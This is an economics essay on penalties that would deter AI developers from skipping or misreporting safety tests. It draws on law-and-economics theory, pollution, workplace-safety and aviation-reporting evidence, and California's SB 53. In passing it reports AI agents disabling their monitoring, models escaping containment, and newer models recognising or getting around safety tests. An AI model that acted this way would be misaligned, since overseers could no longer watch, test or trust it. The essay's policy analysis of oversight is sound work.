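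Shavell's problem concerns compensation after a disaster. It matters much less for a $500 million fine for a skipped test, because the largest developers can pay that fine while they are still in business.

### When delay costs more than the fine

The $100 million gain in the example came from six weeks of extra sales. In a race the gain can be much larger. Suppose the first company to release a new kind of model will earn $20 billion more than the second, and skipping a test raises a developer's chance of being first from 50% to 55%. The expected gain from skipping the test is $1 billion. With a one-in-five chance of being penalized, the penalty would have to be $5 billion, more than three times the European maximum for a company with $50 billion in turnover.

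A game studied in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has the same structure. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 unit and unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it averages nine. Over nine rounds, a company that always chose safe development would advance 9 units, while one that always chose unsafe development would advance 13.5.

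In any single round, unsafe development earns a company more, whatever the other company does. At the end, a company may lose everything, and the chance of that depends on how often it chose the unsafe option. A fine for each unsafe round would have to outweigh both the immediate advantage and the better chance of winning the prize. Real developers probably have even less reason to be careful than the players, because a reckless player can lose only its own winnings, while an AI accident could mostly hurt other people.

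Anthropic says in its prospectus that it may hold back a model for more testing and that this could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company has also made about $750 billion of computing commitments. Some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. If a developer with such agreements delays a new model, it keeps paying for computers that the model could be using profitably.

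The race also gives developers a reason to accept a strong rule. If every company has to run a six-week test, the delay doesn't put any of them behind the others. A company that wants to test properly may welcome a penalty large enough to make its rivals comply. But a California or European rule can't reassure it about a foreign laboratory that doesn't sell its models there.

### Managers who don't pay the penalty

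Becker's model treats the company as one decision-maker, but a manager cancelled Veldane's test. That manager might earn a $2 million bonus for releasing on time and leave before the company pays a fine. Shareholders would bear the cost. They could tie bonuses to completed tests, but they would first need to know that managers were skipping tests.

Shareholders and managers also view the risk of a sanction differently. A fund that owns shares in fifty companies can absorb a large fine on one of them, but a manager cannot spread the risk to their career in the same way. A modest personal penalty might therefore influence the manager more than a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars on the company.

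### Penalties before harm, daily fines, personal liability and orders to stop

SB 53 and the EU AI Act already penalise some failures before anyone gets hurt, which avoids most of Shavell's problem. Lawmakers could go further and require developers to pay a deposit before release, which they would get back when they produced the test log. If the regulator could always recognise a false log, a deposit of just over $100 million would remove the gain in the example. If it missed four out of five false logs, the deposit would have to be $500 million. But the government would already hold the money, so it wouldn't have to sue to collect it.

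*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) presents a more general version of this idea. A company decides whether to enter a market that charges an entry fee, and the regulator designs rules to make compliance the company's best choice. The theory assumes that companies act rationally and allows for them to combine evidence strategically to get around a badly designed rule. Real developers could do that by choosing which test results to submit.

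Daily fines work well once a regulator knows about a violation, because the chance of paying is then close to 100%. The fine only has to exceed what the company gains each day from the violation. Hawley and Blumenthal's minimum of $1 million a day would be less than 1% of OpenAI's daily revenue of about $137 million, so it might not stop a profitable release. EU competition law allows fines of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a company to comply, which for OpenAI would be nearly $7 million a day. A daily fine is less effective against a violation nobody has found, although the amount owed grows while the company hides it.

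Personal liability changes the manager's own incentives. American law already requires the chief executives of listed companies to certify financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. A similar rule could require a named executive to sign the record of each promised safety test, which would give the executive a good reason to ask for the test log. But companies often cover their executives' legal costs or insure them, so a personal fine has to be one the company can't reimburse. Executives may also try to shift the blame to a junior engineer.

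An order to stop using or selling a model takes away the gain. If Veldane skips a six-week test to release early, six weeks off the market cancels much of the advantage. The loss also rises with the company's size, without anyone calculating a fine. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days in June. A withdrawal of that length would lose OpenAI about $1.3 billion in sales if the model brought in half its revenue, less whatever customers spent on its older models. That is close to the European maximum fine.

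When developers are racing each other, an order to stop is probably the strongest of these sanctions because it delays the developer. It also hurts customers who did nothing wrong, so officials may hesitate to use it against a popular model. The Commission can order a withdrawal itself, while California would have to ask a court for one under its general laws.

### Fines for water pollution

Research on other industries can test the theory. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills under 23 regulatory authorities, using data from 1988 to 1996, when the mills reported their discharges every month. It compared violations before and after fines, accounting for inspections, differences between mills and regulators' tendency to inspect likely offenders.

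One extra fine reduced the chance of a violation across the state by about 64% in the following year and 27% in the year after. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had much less effect than an extra fine.

The size of the fine mattered less than Becker's formula would suggest. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by about 0.11%, so doubling the fine would cut them by roughly 7%. Shimshack and Ward think the mills were mainly learning how willing the regulator was to punish anyone.

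That finding is encouraging for California, where nobody yet knows how readily the Attorney General will enforce SB 53. The few frontier developers watch one another closely, so a first penalty of $1 million might affect how much enforcement they expect far more than it affects their finances. Leaving violations unpunished can have the opposite effect. If the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex ends without a public decision, developers may conclude that the Attorney General is unlikely to pursue the next one.

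But the 64% figure probably overstates what one fine could achieve in AI. The mills' regulators could see most violations in monthly reports, which employees risked prison for falsifying, and no regulator receives a comparable monthly record of safety tests. The mills also had less to gain from a violation, which saved some money on treatment or let them produce more paper, while a developer that skips a test may hope to overtake its main rival.

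### Publicity about workplace safety

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces that faced penalties of at least $40,000. The economist Matthew Johnson compared cases just above that cutoff with cases just below it, which probably involved similar violations but were much less likely to get a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 additional inspections would have, and that injuries also fell.

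Johnson (2022) reports in slides that workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. The effect was larger where unions were stronger and local newspapers were healthier. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared costly reactions from their workers, such as demands backed by a union.

Frontier developers' staff aren't usually unionised, but skilled researchers are scarce and can easily find another job, so they might leave a company that had lied about an escape test. Because newspapers already cover the industry heavily, a press release about a well-known incident would add little, but one that revealed a skipped test could matter much more. California gives up some of the benefit of publicity by keeping incident reports confidential.

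### What combined enforcement achieved

The broadest evidence comes from *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a Campbell Collaboration review that combined the results of many earlier studies. It examined laws, punishments, regulatory measures such as inspections, and combinations of these separately. Laws and punishments had little or no measurable effect by themselves, and results for regulatory measures were mixed. Combinations had the most consistent effect on both companies and individuals.

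This is compatible with the results from the paper mills, because the review averaged very different offences and methods. Many of the studies could measure only whether punished companies offended again, so they missed any effect on other companies, which is where Shimshack and Ward found most of a fine's effect.

For AI developers, the review supports using several tools together, such as an auditor who checks the test log, a fine for a missing test and an order that keeps the model off the market until the test is done. The evidence is indirect because the companies in the earlier studies mostly faced established rules, such as those on pollution and workplace safety, and few of them could earn the amount of the maximum penalty in ten minutes.

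### When a fine becomes a price

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six centres began fining parents 10 shekels, about $3, for collecting their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

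Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that before the fine, parents had felt they were imposing on the teachers when they were late. The fine turned lateness into a service parents could buy, and they kept treating it as acceptable after the fine ended.

A $1 million maximum penalty could have a similar effect on a developer. Before SB 53, Veldane's managers might have felt bound by a public promise. Now a lawyer can tell them that breaking it would cost at most $1 million, which they can add to the launch budget.

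The comparison has limits. The parents paid for ordinary lateness and were not found to have broken the law, while a developer that violates SB 53 may also face questions from customers, employees and other regulators. Large companies are also more used to calculating legal costs than parents are, so a fine may displace less goodwill. Still, California could make its penalty harder to treat as a price by requiring the developer to withdraw the model until it runs the missing test. Veldane would then pay the $1 million and also lose the six weeks it had tried to save.

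## When penalties discourage testing and disclosure

Larger penalties could also backfire. A developer that expects a government to punish it for what its tests reveal may run fewer tests, keep fewer records or promise less in its safety framework. Tougher enforcement could then leave regulators, buyers and the developer itself knowing less about its models.

### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

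A seller that must publish whatever it learns gains less from learning it, because it can't hide bad news. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, still concluded that disclosure should be mandatory for sellers. In that model, people spent too much on acquiring information when they were free to stay silent, so reducing their incentive to acquire it was an improvement.

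In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) modeled companies that can pay to learn how much harm their products will cause buyers. If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and hide bad ones. Buyers only partly distrust a company that publishes nothing, because it may never have run a test. Since a company loses less from a bad result when it can hide it, more companies test, and more good results reach buyers. Polinsky and Shavell proved that this benefit can outweigh the harm from hidden bad results, although they found no simple rule for when it does.

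Suppose a developer can run a $5 million test that has an 80% chance of a good result. The developer would earn $110 million from its model after publishing a good result and $65 million after publishing a bad one. If customers knew it had run no test, it would earn $100 million. If the developer legally stayed silent, customers would suspect it was hiding a bad result, and it would earn $95 million.

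| Rule | Average profit if it tests | Average profit if it doesn't | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is voluntary | $102 million | $95 million | Test |
| Duty to disclose results | $96 million | $100 million | Don't test |
| Duty to disclose and duty to test | $96 million | $95 million | Test |

In the second row, the developer avoids the test because a bad result would now drive away customers. In the third, it faces a $25 million penalty for a missing test and a one in five chance of paying it. This lowers the average profit from not testing by $5 million, just enough to make the developer run the test. If the test also delayed the launch, the penalty would have to be far larger.

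Polinsky and Shavell agree that a disclosure duty would do no harm if the government could perfectly control how much companies test. In practice, regulators know too little to do that. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and needn't test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke. An AI developer could similarly satisfy a duty to run "an escape test" by running an easy one.

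The problem also disappears in their basic model if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, however careful they were. Buyers then know they will get compensation, so news about risk doesn't affect what they buy. This helps less with AI, because a developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe.

### How disclosures become evidence

In its suit against OpenAI, California relies on several of the company's own publications. The state cites the October report that agents had disabled monitoring and, Boone notes, research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The California Attorney General also points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps the state argue that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable.

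A lawyer at another developer might conclude that the company should study these problems less, or at least stop writing about them. But saying little hasn't protected OpenAI, since the state also accuses it of hiding the extent of its failures. And OpenAI published the October report soon after California served it with a subpoena, so the threat of a lawsuit evidently didn't stop it.

SB 53 gives developers a more direct reason to promise less, because removing a promise from their framework lowers the risk of a penalty even if their tests stay the same.

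### What developers have changed so far

Several developers weakened their commitments or published less in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That month it also released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safeguards were adequate.

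Fear of penalties does not explain the 2025 changes well. SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026, and OpenAI's new wording was explicitly about competitors. The fall in Stanford's transparency scores has other possible causes, including changes to the index. Copyright lawsuits may have made developers more secretive about their training data, but that would be an effect of legal pressure, not of safety enforcement.

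Anthropic's change fits the objection better, since it came about eight weeks after California made breaking a framework punishable. However, Anthropic argued that stopping alone while its competitors continued would not make the world safer, and a maximum penalty of $1 million seems too small to have driven the decision. Although Anthropic was promising less, it also committed to regular risk reports, which increased its disclosure.

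None of this reveals which tests developers privately decided not to run. The evidence so far is therefore weak in both directions.

### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

A government can encourage disclosure by lowering the penalty for offenders who report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) studied such schemes in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. The authority saves the cost of finding these offenders, who accept a certain but smaller penalty instead of risking a large one.

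Economists usually recommend setting the penalty for a self-reported violation equal to the expected penalty for staying silent. If a developer faces a one in five chance of paying $500 million for a skipped test, it should owe $100 million if it reports itself. Skipping the test then costs as much on average as before, so the discount doesn't weaken deterrence. But Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, explain that the discount must be somewhat larger because a company can report only the violations it finds, and looking for them costs money.

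The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a discount of this kind since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that discovers a violation through its own checks can have the penalty reduced or waived if it reports the violation within 21 days, normally corrects it within 60, and takes steps to prevent another. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. Veldane could have met similar terms if a manager had discovered the missing escape test in March, because the company could then have reported it and completed the six-week test within 60 days.

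Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether facilities that used the policy became cleaner. They matched 688 of them with others in the same industry that had identical recent records of inspections, violations and enforcement. The full sample had 19,986 facilities, which they followed for up to five years. Those that had reported themselves later had 20% fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills from ruptured tanks, than the comparison group. Regulators also inspected them 17% less often.

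Abnormal releases fell by 23% at facilities with clean records. Facilities with recent violations showed no statistically significant change, and regulators didn't ease inspections for them. Even with matching, some companies may have reported themselves because they had already decided to improve.

Companies mostly used the policy for small offences. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the typical self-reported violation was minor and more likely to concern paperwork than emissions. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that reported themselves with 551 that regulators had caught. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led companies to report, which counts against the theory that companies report because they fear getting caught. Toffel and Short cite earlier studies that did find a link.

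If a government reduces penalties for developers that report their own failures, an AI developer might admit to filing reports late but hide that it skipped a test of whether its model could escape containment. The government could discourage this by offering the largest reductions for the failures it would find hardest to discover itself.

Developers that disclose their own failures shouldn't be excused from every penalty. Guerrero and Innes compared pollution across American states from 1989 to 2003, as many passed laws to encourage companies to check their own compliance. Some laws gave companies "privilege", which kept their internal audits from being used as evidence, and some gave immunity from penalties. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce pollution, but sweeping immunity increased it, apparently because companies had less reason to prevent violations. The published version,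 *Self-Policing Statutes* (2013), reports the same contrast between privilege and sweeping immunity.

Privilege would be riskier for AI than for pollution. An inspector can sample a polluted river, but the only proof that Veldane skipped its test may be an internal email. If the law protected that email, the state might have no case.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet crashed in the mountains of northern Virginia, killing 92 people. United Airlines had warned its own pilots after an earlier incident, but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to General Aviation News (2012). After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited reports of such close calls. It received none, because pilots wouldn't admit mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences.

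In 1976 the FAA handed the collection of safety reports to NASA, which had no power to punish pilots. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes how this worked. NASA forwarded reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. Analysts removed everything that might identify anyone from the other reports, usually aiming to finish within 72 hours. Before doing so, they could telephone the sender for details. If someone filed a report in time, the FAA generally waived disciplinary action against everyone involved, with exceptions such as gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

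Reports soon led to repairs. In 1979, for example, they prompted an airport to resurface a dangerously slippery runway. Aviation groups told evaluators that the system had clear safety benefits, but the FAA's responses were largely negative. Its head, Langhorne Bond, thought the immunity was stopping the agency from enforcing its rules. He tried to remove the immunity, then compromised after protests.

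The sudden flow of reports is good evidence that people will disclose more when the recipient can't punish them. It is weaker evidence about which part of the design encouraged them to report, since NASA's involvement, anonymity and immunity were introduced at almost the same time. It also doesn't prove that flying became safer. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in 2020 that the FAA still hadn't evaluated whether a later programme, which favours correcting violations over punishing them, was improving safety.

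People who shouldn't have immunity also seek it. In January 2006, a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours, according to the US Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, the pilots asked to have the accident accepted into a separate programme that protects airline employees who report violations. AIN's *FAA-Industry Safety Program Needs Work, DOT Says* (2009) reports that the office, in its audit, called the programme potentially valuable but criticised how the FAA had implemented it.

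The NASA system now has tighter limits. Dyer, in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy*, explains that pilots avoid a penalty only if they report within 10 days and the violation was neither deliberate nor criminal. The FAA can still record the violation, and a pilot can use this protection only once every five years.

A reporting scheme for AI developers could copy aviation's use of a separate recipient more easily than its anonymity. Thousands of pilots can file reports that nobody can trace, but there are so few frontier developers that readers would often recognise the company. A pilot also rarely gains from a mistake, while a developer can profit from skipping a test. It would make more sense to give immunity to individual engineers who report errors and only reduce the company's penalty. California already keeps AI incident reports confidential, but SB 53 doesn't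 bar the Attorney General from using a developer's report against it.

Officials should also be careful about treating many reports as a sign of danger. After the government dismissed striking air traffic controllers in 1981, the FAA cited a fall in reported near misses as evidence that flying was still safe. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, reports that a consumer group then discovered that many reports had never reached the FAA's database. The agency raised its 1984 count from 299 to 589 and found no correlation between near-miss reports and collisions.

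A developer that reported three losses of control, compared with more than 80 at OpenAI, might have safer agents or worse monitoring. If governments based penalties on the number of incidents companies reported, the easiest way for a company to reduce its penalty would be to stop looking for incidents.

### Safe harbours and the danger of a weak standard

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a stated standard. For example, a developer that ran an approved set of escape tests might owe no penalty if its model later escaped. It could then investigate problems without worrying that every unexpected result would be used as evidence of carelessness. Small developers would also know how much testing was enough.

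A safe harbour based on a weak standard could protect weak testing. If lawmakers had approved a test with 20 attempts and a developer knew that its model often escaped after 200, the safe harbour would reward the developer for stopping at 20. Developers would also have good reason to lobby for an easy test and oppose updates. Even a standard that was demanding at first could become too weak within months, because newer models may recognise the test or find ways around it.

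Polinsky and Shavell found a related problem with negligence law, under which a company is liable only if it took less care than the law required. Companies in their model take exactly the required care, so they never pay for harm. They then have the same incentives to learn about risks as they would without liability, and a disclosure duty can again discourage testing.

A narrower safe harbour would avoid the worst of these problems. It could expire after a year and cover only the dangers that the approved tests check for. A developer would lose its protection if it hid a result or already knew of a danger that the tests had missed. Signing the European code of practice gives a developer even less protection, because the Commission can still find a breach.

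### Which failures should cost most

The earlier example also suggests how to rank the penalties. Suppose the developer must test and publish the results, and has a one in five chance of being penalized if it skips a test or falsely reports a pass. The table shows how large the penalty for each violation would have to be to remove the gain from it, depending on what happens when a developer honestly reports a bad result.

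| After an honest bad result | Penalty for a missing test | Penalty for falsely reporting a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The developer loses some customers | $20 million | $225 million |
| It loses customers and pays a $10 million fine | $30 million | $275 million |
| It pays no fine but can't release the model | $85 million | $550 million |

Concealment should carry the largest penalty and failure to test the next largest, because a developer that already has a bad result gains more by hiding it than it would have gained by not testing. A developer that honestly reports a bad result should not be fined for it, since a fine would make hiding results or not testing more attractive.

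A government can't protect the developer from every consequence of a bad result. If the model is dangerous, officials may have to keep it off the market, as in the last row, and that will discourage testing more than a small fine would. They can compensate by raising the other two penalties and by letting the developer release the model once it has fixed the problem. If a developer reports a bad result and releases the model anyway, in violation of an order or its own framework, it should be penalized for releasing the model and not for reporting the result.

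SB 53 sets the same $1 million maximum penalty for skipping a promised test and for lying about the result, although a court can take severity into account.

Lawmakers should also require tests before they penalise bad disclosures. Otherwise, the developer that looks hardest for problems will have the most to lose. Lawmakers could first require developers to run specific tests and preserve the logs, then penalise missing tests and false reports, with lower penalties for companies that come forward. They should not add a safe harbour until regulators have seen enough results to know whether the standard is demanding.

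Better checking would allow smaller, more realistic penalties. If auditors reran a random sample of tests and raised the chance of catching a false pass to one in two, the $225 million penalty in the first row could fall to $90 million.
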